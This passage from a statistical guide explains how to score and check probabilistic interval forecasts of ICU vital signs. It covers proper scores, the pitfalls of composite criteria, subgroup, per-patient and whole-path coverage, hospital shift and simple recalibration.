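A developer who knows the correct quantiles gains nothing by reporting narrower, wider or shifted ones. The last row is the model that had perfect coverage because its errors canceled, and the score penalizes it too. Propriety applies only to the average score, so for any one patient an incorrect range can score better than the correct one by chance.

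Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that proper scores remain proper when averaged over cases. They also recommend looking at each horizon separately, because long horizons tend to have larger scores and can dominate the average.

### Scores for more than two quantiles

The interval score ignores P50. The weighted interval score (WIS) adds the median and any number of further intervals. With median m and K intervals, it is

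WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] ÷ (K + ½),

where ISₖ is the score of the k-th interval and αₖ the share it is meant to miss. For P10 = 62, P50 = 71, P90 = 82 and a reading of 58, the median is off by 13 and the interval score is 60, so the WIS is (6.5 + 6) ÷ 1.5 = 8.3 mmHg. For a model with only these three quantiles, the WIS is always two-thirds of their summed pinball loss, so the Temporal Fusion Transformer and similar networks already train on it.

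Epidemiologists use the score widely. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected many teams' predictions of cases and deaths, asked for 11 intervals and a median. *EpiFlow* (2026) describes the WIS as the de facto standard for probabilistic forecasts in epidemiology, and *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) reports it alongside the interval score for the 80% interval.

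With many evenly spaced quantiles, the WIS approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which covers the whole forecast distribution F:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

The term 1{x ≥ y} is 0 below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upward, so the integral measures how far the forecast distribution is from a single step at the true value. If a model forecasts a normal distribution with a mean of 71 and a standard deviation of 8, a reading of 58 gives a CRPS of 8.8 mmHg. A forecast of 71 with no uncertainty would score 13 mmHg, its absolute error. Models that forecast a range can therefore be compared on the same scale with models that forecast a single value.

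### Composite criteria with arbitrary weights

Some papers build their own combination of coverage and width. Wang and colleagues ranked methods for intensive care vital signs by the coverage width failure distance criterion (CWFDC), where lower is better:

CWFDC = W/R + ρD/R + β(1 − α + δ − c)².

Here W is the average width, D is the average distance by which the misses fell outside the interval, R is the full range of the measurement and c is the coverage. The small margin δ is α/50, so the target for an 80% interval is 80.4%. The study set ρ to 1 and β to 1,000.

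These weights have no statistical basis. *Optimal Uncertainty-guided Neural Network Training* (2019), which proposed the criterion, presents them as a matter of user preference and specifies only that β "needs to be high enough" for coverage to outweigh a slight gain in width. But the choice can decide which model wins. Take the two models from the start of this section, with R = 180 mmHg:

| | Model A | Model B |
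|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 80% | 76% |
| Average width (mmHg) | 26 | 20 |
| Average distance of misses (mmHg) | 5 | 5 |
| CWFDC with β = 1,000 | **0.19** | 2.07 |
| CWFDC with β = 10 | 0.17 | **0.16** |
| Interval score | 36 | **32** |

The ranking reverses when β is about 17. At β = 1,000, Model B's shortfall of four points counts as much as 346 mmHg of extra width, so Model A would still score better if its ranges were too wide to be useful. In the earlier test with 500 patients, coverage had a margin of ±1.7 points. A well-calibrated model that covered 78.3% by chance would incur a penalty of 0.44, four times the width term for a range of 20 mmHg.

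The more basic problem is that such criteria are not proper. Pinson and Tastu (2014), in *Discussion of "Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts"*, proved this for a related older criterion, the coverage width-based criterion (CWC). The CWC equals the average interval width if coverage reaches its target, and that width multiplied by a penalty factor if it doesn't. According to *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty* (2025), the CWC's inventors wanted to stop forecasters from raising coverage simply by widening their intervals.

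Pinson and Tastu considered outcomes between 0 and 1 that tend to lie near either end. The perfect 90% interval runs from 0.017 to 0.983 and has a CWC of 0.966. A forecaster who ignores the data can issue the interval from 0 to 1 nine times out of ten, at random, and the single value 0.5 the rest of the time. This also covers 90% of outcomes but has a better (lower) CWC of 0.900. The interval score, for which lower is also better, correctly ranks the perfect interval first, at 0.98 compared with 1.65 for the random one.

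CWFDC would catch this trick, because the single values miss by a wide distance, but it is open to another. Suppose half of a unit's patients are stable, with forecast errors that have a standard deviation of 4 mmHg, and half are unstable, with a standard deviation of 16. A developer could widen the ranges for stable patients and narrow them for unstable ones:

| | Correct quantiles | Altered quantiles |
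|---|---|---|
| Coverage, stable patients | 80% | 90% |
| Coverage, unstable patients | 80% | 70% |
| Coverage overall | 80% | 80% |
| Average width (mmHg) | 25.6 | 23.2 |
| Average distance of misses (mmHg) | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| CWFDC with β = 1,000 | 0.185 | **0.182** |
| Interval score | **35.1** | 36.4 |

Overall coverage stays the same, and the width saved on unstable patients exceeds the width added elsewhere. CWFDC therefore improves even though the forecasts have become worse for the patients who most need them. A team that selects models by this criterion will gradually favor models with this fault, even without intending to.

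Wang and colleagues' ranking of their methods may still be right. On hourly data, their Gaussian copula method, which estimates how forecast errors depend on the model's uncertainty, had both the best coverage and the narrowest intervals, so most weights would favor it. On minute-by-minute data, their two methods had better coverage but slightly wider intervals than some rivals, so the ranking depends on the weights. Reporting the interval score as well would have settled the ranking.

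### Why a good score does not prove calibration

A proper score reaches its minimum at the correct quantiles, but a model can score well without being near that minimum. Consider two MAP models:

- Model X is calibrated, and its errors have a standard deviation of 8 mmHg. It covers 80% of readings and scores 28.1.
- Model Y uses the patient's record better, so its errors have a standard deviation of 7 mmHg, but its ranges are 30% too narrow. It covers only 63% of readings and scores 26.7.

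Model Y scores better because its P10 and P90 are closer to the outcomes on average, even though more outcomes fall outside them. A clinician who relied on its 80% label would see nearly twice as many outcomes outside the interval as expected.

Real forecasts show the same effect. Bracher and colleagues compared two models that predicted influenza activity in the United States one week ahead during the 2016–17 season. The model with the better WIS (0.25 against 0.35 percentage points) was less well calibrated. Its 80% intervals contained every outcome, while the other model's contained 88%.

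*Beyond Accuracy* examined this problem in seven models. Five were pretrained (Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong), and two were baselines fitted to each dataset (ARIMA and N-BEATS, a neural network). The six datasets covered product reviews, retail sales, crime reports, patents, glucose and heart rate, and none came from intensive care. The glucose readings were from 16 people who wore a sensor for about ten days, and the heart rates were from volunteers doing a ten-minute breathing exercise.

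The study compared the probabilistic calibration error (PCE), the average gap between hit rates and labels, with the weighted quantile loss, a pinball loss summed over nine quantiles and divided by the size of the true values. The glucose results, in order of point error, were:

| Model | Scaled point error | Weighted quantile loss | PCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 5.84 | 56.6 | 0.031 |
| ARIMA | 5.96 | 56.3 | 0.141 |
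| Moirai 2.0 | 5.99 | 57.9 | 0.033 |
| YingLong | 6.04 | 58.4 | 0.042 |
| TimesFM | 6.05 | 58.2 | 0.050 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 6.36 | 61.2 | 0.036 |
| N-BEATS | 7.33 | 64.9 | 0.092 |

The weighted quantile loss followed the point error almost exactly, but the calibration error (PCE) did not. ARIMA had the lowest loss but the highest PCE because its intervals were far too wide, containing on average 28 percentage points more of the outcomes than their nominal coverage. Similarly, on crime reports, N-BEATS had the lowest loss of all seven models, but its PCE was 0.103, compared with 0.014 to 0.035 for the pretrained models.

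On the datasets other than patents, PCE ranged from 0.012 to 0.077 for the pretrained models and from 0.061 to 0.204 for the baselines. On patents, every model was poorly calibrated, with a PCE of at least 0.154.

A calculation with normally distributed errors shows why these scores track accuracy so closely. Reducing every error by 10% lowers the expected CRPS of a calibrated forecast by 10%. Making the forecast's ranges 40% too wide raises the CRPS by only 3%, even though an 80% interval would then cover 93% of outcomes. The same widening raises the interval score more, by 10%, because that score uses only the outer quantiles. With either score, a modest gain in accuracy can hide a serious calibration error.

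### Splitting the score into its parts

Ranking models by calibration error instead would be a mistake, because the population range of 61 to 90 is calibrated and would beat nearly every real model on that measure. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, gives an example from image recognition, where models assign a probability to each possible label. An earlier study had recommended a recalibration method because it produced very low calibration errors. Resin tested the method on predictions from seven models and confirmed that it cut the calibration error, from 0.00063 to 0.00009 on one set of images. But the Brier score, a proper score based on the squared errors of the probabilities, worsened from 0.0078 to 0.0183. The share of images labeled correctly fell from 95% to 89%, and on a harder set from 78% to 48%.

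Proper scores are therefore still the right basis for ranking, and a decomposition can show how much of a score comes from miscalibration. Allen and colleagues derived one for the interval score:

score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration.

- Uncertainty is the score of the population quantiles. It depends only on the outcomes, so it is the same for every model in the test.
- Discrimination is how much the model would improve on that score if its ranges were perfectly recalibrated. It measures how well the model tells patients apart.
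- Miscalibration is how much the actual ranges lose compared with the recalibrated ones.

If the population range is 61 to 90 and MAP is roughly normal, the parts for Models X and Y are:

| Forecasts | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population range | 39.7 | 0 | 0 | 39.7 |
| Model X | 39.7 | 11.6 | 0 | 28.1 |
| Model Y | 39.7 | 15.1 | 2.1 | 26.7 |

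The final column ranks the models, and the miscalibration column shows that nobody should use Model Y's ranges as they stand. The miscalibration column also shows how much recalibration would lower each score. Model Y's would fall to 24.6, but Model X's would not change, so Model X can improve only by making better use of the record.

To estimate the recalibrated ranges, Allen and colleagues use isotonic distributional regression, an existing method that extends the isotonic regression behind the quantile reliability diagrams to whole distributions. They assume that higher ends of the forecast range go with higher outcomes. The method fails without an assumption like this. According to *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023), which covers the equivalent split for full distributions, the strictest version is degenerate in practice. If every forecast is different,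 each has only one outcome, and recalibrating a forecast just replaces it with that outcome.

*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* further divides the miscalibration of a single quantile into the part that adding a constant would remove and the rest. If the first part is most of a P10's miscalibration, shifting every P10 by the same number of mmHg will remove most of it. The method fits the recalibrated ranges to the test outcomes, so even a perfect model will usually show some miscalibration in a small test.

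Bracher and colleagues use a simpler split, which needs no fitting, into the width of the range, penalties for readings below it and penalties for readings above it. Plotting these parts as stacked bars shows whether a model scores worse because of wide ranges or because of misses on one side. The penalties don't isolate miscalibration, since even the correct forecasts in the earlier table have an average penalty of 7.6.

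### Baselines an intensive care forecast must beat

An interval score of 28 is hard to interpret by itself, because it would be poor for patients whose blood pressure hardly moves and excellent for patients in shock. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same cases, so every test should also score simple baselines on the same windows.

The weaker baseline is the population range, the 10% and 90% quantiles of all training readings. A model that cannot beat it has learned nothing useful about individual patients. The harder one to beat at short horizons is the last value plus the quantiles of past errors:

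1. For each window in the training data, subtract the last reading before the forecast origin from the reading at the horizon.
2. Take the 10% and 90% quantiles of these differences, separately for each horizon.
3. Add them to the new patient's last reading.

If the quantiles for two hours are −9 and +11 mmHg, a patient with a MAP of 71 gets a range of 62 to 82, the same as the model's forecast in the earlier example. Estimating the two ends separately lets the range be asymmetric. Shen, Rumack and colleagues (2025), in *Nowcasting reported covid-19 hospitalizations using de-identified, aggregated medical insurance claims data*, built similar comparison intervals from the past errors of a regression model. They divided each error by the predicted value, so the intervals widened as the predictions rose. The same adjustment suits creatinine, because a change of 0.3 mg/dL is large for a patient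 at 0.9 but small for one at 3.5.

Which baseline is stronger depends on how closely future readings follow current ones. Let r be the correlation between a current reading and the one at the horizon, and σ the standard deviation of readings in the population. If the distribution doesn't change over time, the error from using the last value as the forecast has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − r)). This is smaller than σ only if r is above 0.5, so the last value is usually the stronger baseline at short horizons but can be the weaker one at long horizons.

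The choice of baseline can greatly change how much a model appears to improve on it. With r = 0.7 and normally distributed readings, the population range scores 39.7 and the last-value range 30.8. Model X, at 28.1, is 29% better than the population range but only 9% better than the last-value range. These percentages are skill scores, calculated as 1 minus the ratio of the model's average score to the baseline's. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is. An evaluator should therefore rank models by their average interval scores and use the percentages only to describe the size of the gain, with a confidence interval from resampling whole patients.

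## Finding the patients and moments where coverage fails

Suppose that 90% of a MAP model's forecast windows come from stable patients and 10% from unstable ones. If 86% of the stable patients' readings fall within their ranges but only 26% of the unstable patients' readings do, overall coverage is

0.9 × 86% + 0.1 × 26% = 80%.

The model passes the overall test, although for the patients most likely to need treatment, nearly three out of four readings fall outside the P10 to P90 range. A model that gives every patient a range of about the same width tends to fail this way. To detect this failure, the evaluator has to divide the windows into groups and measure coverage in each.

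### Marginal and conditional coverage

The 80% is the model's marginal coverage, averaged over all patients and moments in the test. The 86% and 26% are conditional coverages, each calculated only over windows that share a feature. Let X be everything in the record at the forecast origin, Y the later reading and C(X) the forecast range. Marginal coverage is P(Y ∈ C(X)). The strictest conditional coverage is P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x), the coverage for patients with exactly the record x.

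Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of all patients but for none of those under 25. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, imagines a method with a 5% error rate that is wrong for 10% of men and no women. Its ranges are then too narrow for men and wider than necessary for women.

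### Why no method can guarantee coverage for everyone

No useful method can guarantee 80% coverage for every possible record without assumptions about the data. Vovk proved this, as did Lei and Wasserman in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012). A method that kept the guarantee for every possible distribution would have to give almost every patient a range of infinite expected length. The exception is a record so simple that many patients share it exactly, such as one containing only sex and blood group.

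A record with continuous measurements practically never repeats, so even a very large dataset contains nobody with exactly the new patient's record. The data therefore cannot rule out that such patients behave quite differently from everyone else, and a method that must be right even in that case has to allow for any value. Real models avoid this problem because they are built on the assumption that patients with similar records have similar outcomes. That assumption is usually reasonable, but the data cannot prove it.

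Barber and colleagues considered a weaker guarantee of 80% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to widen the range until it covers 98% of all readings. Even if the remaining 2% all came from one group with a tenth of the patients, that group would still have 80% coverage. With normally distributed errors, however, a 98% range is 1.8 times as wide as an 80% range. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better without assumptions, because "every group" includes arbitrary collections of patients who have nothing in common.

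These theorems rule out guarantees, but good forecasts are still possible because the correct quantiles have 80% coverage for everyone. The theorems still allow guarantees for a short list of named groups, which *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists as one way around the theorem. Evaluators can also measure coverage in such groups, so their task is to choose the right ones.

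### Which groups to check first

A sensible order starts with differences between the forecasts themselves, then moves to the patient's condition and finally to other characteristics:

1. **Measurement.** A model can be calibrated for MAP but not for temperature, so the evaluator should never pool them.
2. **Horizon.** Ranges that are right at ten minutes may be too narrow at two hours, especially if the model feeds its forecasts back as inputs.
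3. **Current value.** A MAP of 50 often rises because staff treat it or because the reading was partly a fluke. A model that allows too little for this will have too few readings at or below P10 when the current value is low.
4. **Recent volatility.** The standard deviation of MAP over the previous two hours separates stable from unstable patients.
5. **Treatment status.** For patients already on a vasopressor, the next reading depends partly on how staff adjust the dose.
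6. **Hospital or unit.** Equipment, patients and treatment habits all differ.
7. **Age.** Younger patients may be rare in the training data.
8. **Sex.** Coverage can differ even if the model doesn't use sex as an input.
9. **Density of measurement.** Patients with few recent readings should get wider ranges, and the evaluator should check whether they are wide enough.

For each group, the evaluator needs the coverage and the P10 and P90 hit rates, with confidence intervals from resampling whole patients. After checking single features, the evaluator will usually find it most useful to check current value combined with recent volatility, because staff most want to anticipate a low and unsteady pressure.

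These checks can distinguish between models with similar overall coverage. *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* (2025) compared forecasts of how long patients would stay in Swiss intensive care units. Three methods had correct overall coverage, but only two of them also had correct coverage at different values of the variable used for prediction. Those two had clearly better interval scores.

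Pooling data from several hospitals can hide coverage errors within a patient group. If 70% of unstable patients' readings fall within their P10 to P90 ranges at one hospital and 90% at another of the same size, the pooled figure is 80%, exactly the target. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) found errors cancelling in this way in 106,488 eICU records from 82 hospitals. Its forecasts were of whether patients would die in the hospital, and each was a set of outcomes (survival, death, both or neither) meant to contain the actual outcome 90% of the time.

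With a logistic regression model and all test hospitals pooled, calibrating separately for patients with and without a particular measurement on record cut the larger of the two groups' coverage errors from 4.0 to 2.1 percentage points. When the error was calculated within each hospital and then averaged, the improvement was only 0.45 points, mainly because errors in opposite directions no longer canceled.

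Evaluators should calculate coverage separately for each hospital, then average the absolute differences from the 80% target. Even with perfectly calibrated forecasts, coverage in a hospital with 100 independent readings will differ by chance from 80% by about three percentage points on average.

### The error of grouping by outcome

Every variable used for grouping must already be in the record at the forecast origin. Even a forecast with the correct probabilities will show poor coverage if patients are grouped by what happened later, such as whether their blood pressure collapsed.

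Suppose a model forecasts MAP two hours ahead for 1,000 patients. MAP at that time is normally distributed with a mean of 75 mmHg for 900 of them and 62 mmHg for the other 100, with a standard deviation of 8 mmHg in both groups. The model distinguishes the two groups and forecasts the correct distribution for each, giving the first a range of 65 to 85 mmHg and the second a range of 52 to 72 mmHg. Coverage is 80% in both groups.

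If we select only the patients whose MAP turned out to be below 60, about 27 come from the first group and about 40 from the second. All 27 values in the first group fall outside the P10 to P90 range, because 60 is below that group's P10. In the second group, 10 values fall outside the range. Coverage among the selected patients is therefore 30 out of 67, or 45%, even though nobody could have made a better forecast.

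A worse model could score better on this test. If a developer moved every range down by 10 mmHg, coverage among the collapsed patients would rise to 92%, but overall coverage would fall to 51%.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated the same effect in a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. A perfect forecaster had an average error of 0.64, compared with 2.51 for an "extremist" who added 2.5 to every forecast. Among the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was 1.16 and the perfect forecaster's was 1.35. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that forecasters who expect scrutiny only after extreme events have an incentive to exaggerate the risk of such events. A hospital that reviewed its forecasts only after cardiac arrests would give its forecast suppliers this incentive.

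Some groupings depend on the outcome in less obvious ways. Xu and colleagues rebalanced their training data using volatility labels that depend on readings after the forecast origin, so those labels would be the wrong groups for a coverage test. Patients who started a vasopressor during the forecast period would also be the wrong group, since staff often start one because blood pressure has fallen.

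Grouping patients by outcome measures how often the model gave a warning, which is different from coverage. In the example, P10 was below 60 for 100 patients, including 40 of the 67 whose pressure collapsed. This detection rate means little without the number of false alarms. You et al. show how far detection and coverage can differ. One of their models had an overall coverage of 89.5%, but its prediction sets included death for only 16.1% of the patients who died. Calibrating by both risk and outcome raised that share to 90.8%, but the sets for 64% of all patients then contained both survival and death, and so did not predict either outcome.

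### Many small groups

If true coverage is 80%, the 95% margin of error for measured coverage is ±7.8 percentage points for a group with 100 independent readings, ±3.9 for 400 and ±2.5 for 1,000. *Colorful Pinball* (2025) therefore recommends hundreds of cases per group. Under the clustering assumed earlier, 100 patients with 30 windows each provide about as much information as 440 independent readings.

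The lowest coverage found in any group tends to fall as an evaluator checks more groups. If a perfectly calibrated model is tested on 40 groups of 100 independent readings each, the lowest coverage will be about 71% on average. The simplest protection is to choose a short list of groups before seeing the results.

If the groups are fixed but small, as with hospitals, the evaluator can pull each estimate toward the overall figure. Let s be the standard error of a hospital's coverage and t the standard deviation of true coverage between hospitals. The adjusted gap is

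observed gap × t² ÷ (t² + s²).

If true coverage varies between hospitals around 80% with a standard deviation (t) of 5 points, a hospital with 60% coverage over 16 independent readings probably has true coverage closer to 80% than to 60%. The standard error (s) of its observed coverage is 10 points, so the shrinkage factor, t²/(t² + s²), is 0.2. The best estimate moves that fraction of the way from 80% to 60%, which gives 76%. With 400 readings, s would be 2 points and the estimate would be about 63%, close to the observed value.

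Software can also search for the group with the worst coverage. A common method searches "slabs", sets of cases in which one feature, or a weighted sum of several, lies between two limits. *TabReliBench* (2026) considers one feature at a time and requires each slab to contain at least a fifth of the cases searched. It searches one half of the test data and measures coverage in the chosen slab on the other half. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) mainly uses the same data for both steps because this reveals potential failures more readily, though it acknowledges that the results are biased. Using the same data is suitable for finding groups that may have poor coverage, but any coverage figure an evaluator reports should come from patients not used in the search.

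Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, propose training a second model to predict the misses. If every patient's coverage is 80%, nothing in the record can help to predict which readings will fall outside their ranges. A second model that predicts them better than the constant 80% is therefore evidence of a failure. The procedure is:

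1. Score each test window as 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss.
2. Divide the patients into five parts, train a classifier on four of them to predict the score from the record at the forecast origin, and apply it to the fifth. Repeat until every window has a prediction.
3. Where the prediction is above 80%, take the score minus 0.8. Where it is below, take 0.8 minus the score.
4. Average the results.

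The average estimates how far coverage typically is from 80%, in either direction. In the opening example, a classifier that identified the unstable windows perfectly would give 0.9 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.108, or 10.8 percentage points. A less capable classifier gives a lower figure on average, so the method tends to underestimate the gap.

Braun and colleagues tested it on simulated data with eight features, only one of which affected how widely the outcomes varied. They compared 90% ranges of constant width with perfect ones, using 1,500 test cases:

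| Check | Constant-width ranges | Perfect ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap found by the classifier | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |
| Average gap across clusters of similar cases | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Coverage in the worst slab | 74% | 79% |

The true gap for the constant-width ranges was 9.8 points. Clustering detected almost none of it, while the slab search falsely detected a gap in the perfect ranges. For routine use, Braun and colleagues recommend LightGBM, a fast boosted-tree program. An evaluator of P10 to P90 forecasts should run the procedure separately for each end of the range, with targets of 10% and 90%.

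### Coverage within one patient

A model's P10 to P90 range could contain 80% of measured values at every hour of the day because it contained 80% of each patient's values, or because it contained every value for four patients in five and none for the fifth. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2022), in *Conformal Prediction with Temporal Quantile Adjustments*, call coverage across patients at a given time cross-sectional and coverage over time within one patient longitudinal. A nurse who looks after one patient for a whole shift sees that patient's longitudinal coverage.

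Lin and colleagues forecast white blood cell counts for MIMIC patients, using 192 for training, 100 for calibration and 100 for testing, and scored 20 time steps per patient. Standard conformal ranges, meant to cover 90% of results, covered 90.1% overall but only 62% in the tenth of patients with the lowest coverage. A network trained to output quantiles directly covered 86.9% overall and also 62% in its worst-covered tenth.

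Some of this spread is due to chance, since a patient with 20 results can easily have several misses. If every result had an independent 90% chance of falling in its range, the worst-covered tenth of patients would have about 75% coverage. The remaining shortfall of about 13 points means that misses were concentrated in particular patients. Any report of per-patient coverage needs a benchmark like this one, which an evaluator can produce by simulating hits and misses with the same number of results for each patient.

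*Conformal Prediction Intervals with Temporal Dependence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2022) proves that no method with finite ranges can guarantee longitudinal coverage, meaning coverage across the hours of each patient's stay, without assumptions about the data. The successive hours of one patient's stay are not exchangeable, even though different patients may be.

### Testing for runs of misses

A patient with 80% coverage overall may still have had all the misses in one night. To check for runs of misses, the evaluator selects forecasts that don't overlap, so two-hour forecasts must start at least two hours apart. The evaluator then compares how often a miss follows a miss with how often a miss follows a hit.

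Suppose that a miss follows 12% of hits and 52% of misses. The overall miss rate is still 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 52% = 20%, so coverage is 80%. But the chance of four misses in a row is 0.2 × 0.52³ = 2.8%, compared with 0.16% if misses were independent.

Two different problems can produce this pattern. The misses may come in runs, or some patients may simply have more misses than others. Shuffling separates the two:

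1. Count how often one miss directly follows another in the same patient.
2. Shuffle the order of each patient's hits and misses, which leaves the patient's coverage unchanged, and count again.
3. Repeat the shuffle 1,000 times. If the real count exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, misses come in runs.

The evaluator should also note whether consecutive misses fall on the same side of the range. Four readings in a row below P10 suggest that the forecasts have not adjusted to a change in the patient, whereas misses on alternating sides suggest that the range is too narrow.

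For long records, *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) reports the largest coverage error in any stretch of 100 or 250 consecutive forecasts. If a monitor's values arrive every five minutes, 250 values span about 21 hours. Like the worst group, the worst stretch looks bad partly by chance, so it also needs a simulated benchmark.

### One reading or the whole path

Calibration at each step, known as pointwise coverage, doesn't imply that a patient's pressure will stay within all twelve ranges of OmniTFT's two-hour forecast 80% of the time. Readers may assume it will if a screen joins the ranges into a shaded band.

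If the errors at the twelve steps were independent, the whole path would stay inside the band about 7% of the time (0.8¹²). If each path were either inside at every step or outside at every step, the figure would be 80%. It can't be higher, because only 80% of paths are inside the band at the first step. The figure for real blood pressure is somewhere in between. For example, if 95% of readings inside the band are followed by another reading inside it, about 46% of paths stay inside throughout.

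Whole-path coverage, also called simultaneous coverage, is the probability that every reading in a forecast falls within the range predicted for it. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) distinguishes it from pointwise coverage by the kind of decision each supports. A band with 80% whole-path coverage covers at least 80% of readings at each step, but *Conformal Prediction Bands for Multivariate Functional Data* (2021) notes that the reverse is not true: a band that covers 80% of readings at each step may have less than 80% whole-path coverage.

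To test whether a band covers a patient's whole path of readings, the evaluator counts a forecast as a hit only if every reading in the forecast period falls inside the band. Paths with missing readings are easier to cover, so they need a separate count.

A developer can build a band that contains the whole path 80% of the time by dividing the permitted error among the steps, as *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes. With twelve steps, each range may miss 20% ÷ 12 = 1.7% of the time, so each must be a 98.3% range. If errors are normally distributed, this makes the band 1.9 times as wide as the P10 to P90 range. The method is safe however the errors at different steps are related, but the band is wider than necessary when they tend to occur together.

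### Why the band cannot give the time below 65 mmHg

Clinicians may care less about a single reading than about how long pressure will stay low. Separate quantiles at each step cannot answer that question, even if they are perfect. Suppose that P10 is exactly 65 mmHg at all twelve steps, so that each reading has a 10% chance of being 65 or lower, and let each reading stand for ten minutes. The table compares the two extremes:

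| Time at or below 65 mmHg | Low readings coincide | Low readings are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Chance of any | 10% | 72% |
| Chance of an hour or more | 10% | 0.05% |
| P90 | 0 minutes | 30 minutes |
| P95 | 120 minutes | 30 minutes |

In the first column's unit, one patient in ten has two hours of low pressure and the others have none, while in the second column's unit most patients have a brief dip. Both units have the same forecast band, from which a reader can calculate only the average time at low pressure. Someone who read the P10 line as a possible path would expect two hours of low pressure, which is almost impossible in the second unit.

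A model that generates complete paths can supply the missing information, which is how errors at different steps depend on each other. The analyst simulates several hundred paths for the patient, measures the time below 65 in each, and takes the quantiles of those times. *Foundation Model Forecasts* describes ways to build such paths from separate forecasts by adding an estimate of the dependence, but warns that they carry no guarantee unless the model is correct, so the resulting quantiles need their own calibration test. The analyst can also train a model to predict the duration directly. The same reasoning applies to the lowest pressure in the next two hours.

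### New hospitals and later periods

Coverage can change at a new hospital because the patient mix differs or because the same kind of patient behaves differently there. If the model from the opening example moved to a hospital where 30% of windows were unstable, its coverage would fall to 0.7 × 86% + 0.3 × 26% = 68%, even if coverage within each group stayed the same. An evaluator can predict a loss caused by patient mix from the group figures and the new hospital's mix, but needs outcomes from that hospital to detect a loss caused by patients behaving differently.

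For vital signs, the most direct evidence is OmniTFT's uneven calibration in outside databases. Evidence from classification models shows how far coverage can fall. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models for chronic kidney disease that produced sets of possible diagnoses, meant to include the correct one 90% of the time. Coverage fell from 97% on the original validation data to between 22% and 25% on MIMIC patients. Two of the models still gave a single diagnosis to at least 99% of those patients, and it was wrong for about three quarters of them. This is an extreme case because the two populations were very different, but nothing in the models' output would have alerted a user to the errors.

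For changes over time, the clearest comparison comes from electricity demand. Lin and colleagues split the same data in two ways, once at random and once so that the test days came after all the others. They again used 90% ranges:

| Method and split | Overall coverage | Worst-covered tenth of days |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal ranges, random split | 89.9% | 68.8% |
| Conformal ranges, later test days | 88.6% | 58.5% |
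| Quantile network, random split | 85.5% | 65.0% |
| Quantile network, later test days | 80.4% | 47.6% |

The conformal ranges lost only about one point of coverage overall but ten points on the worst days, so a hospital that monitored only average coverage might not notice such a drop. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, found a similar problem in Australian electricity data, where the coverage of standard conformal ranges stayed far below 90% for a long period. They also proved an upper limit on the loss of coverage, and this limit is small when new cases differ little from old ones. But a hospital cannot calculate the limit in advance, because it depends on how the hospital's outcomes differ from those in the calibration data.

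### Why an unusual patient may get a narrow range

A quantile model may forecast a narrow range for a patient unlike almost any in the training data, because it learns how much outcomes varied among similar patients without accounting for how few of them there were. If the training data contain only five patients like the new one, and their MAPs two hours later were between 68 and 73 mmHg, a flexible model may learn a range of 68 to 73. Even if all six patients were alike, the new patient's reading would fall between the lowest and highest of the other five only two thirds of the time.

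Outside the training data, the width of the P10 to P90 range depends on how the model extrapolates. Boosted trees treat all values beyond their last split alike, so if the last split on creatinine is at 6 mg/dL, a patient at 12 gets a width learned from patients just above 6. Filling in missing values with typical ones causes a related problem. A patient with no lactate measurement gets the training median as input, and so may get an average patient's range.

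Coverage failures can also be exposed by grouping forecasts by how unusual the record is, for example by the number of inputs outside the middle 98% of their training values, or by the width of the range. Grouping by width is legitimate because the width is fixed at the forecast origin. If coverage is 80% overall but 65% among the narrowest fifth of ranges, the model is overconfident where it appears most certain. Grouping by width cannot detect a failure if all the ranges are equally wide, and neither grouping can test the model on kinds of patients who are missing from both the training and test data.

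## Recalibrating an interval and keeping it calibrated

If P10 or P90 has the wrong hit rate, a developer can often correct it without retraining the model. The developer should calculate the correction from patients whose data were not used to train or test the model.

### Shifting each quantile

The simplest repair adds a constant to each quantile. For P10, it works as follows:

1. For each held-out reading, subtract the P10 forecast from the outcome.
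2. Find the 10% quantile of these differences.
3. Add it to every future P10.

The same steps correct P50 and P90, using the 50% and 90% quantiles of their differences. The model with hit rates of 4%, 35% and 84% in the earlier example needs shifts of +3.8, +3.0 and +2.3 mmHg. Its forecast of 62, 71 and 82 mmHg becomes 65.8, 74.0 and 84.3 mmHg. This moves P10 from below the usual limit of 65 mmHg to above it. Coverage stays at 80%, but the misses are now split evenly above and below the range, which is 1.5 mmHg narrower.

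A constant shift cannot correct errors that vary between forecasts. The model whose P10 values of 52, 60 and 68 were too extreme had an overall hit rate of exactly 10%, so its shift would be zero. When it gave a P10 of 68, readings at or below that value would still be nearly twice as common as forecast. A constant shift in mg/dL also suits creatinine poorly, but calculating the differences on a logarithmic scale makes the shift a percentage.

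### Conformalized quantile regression

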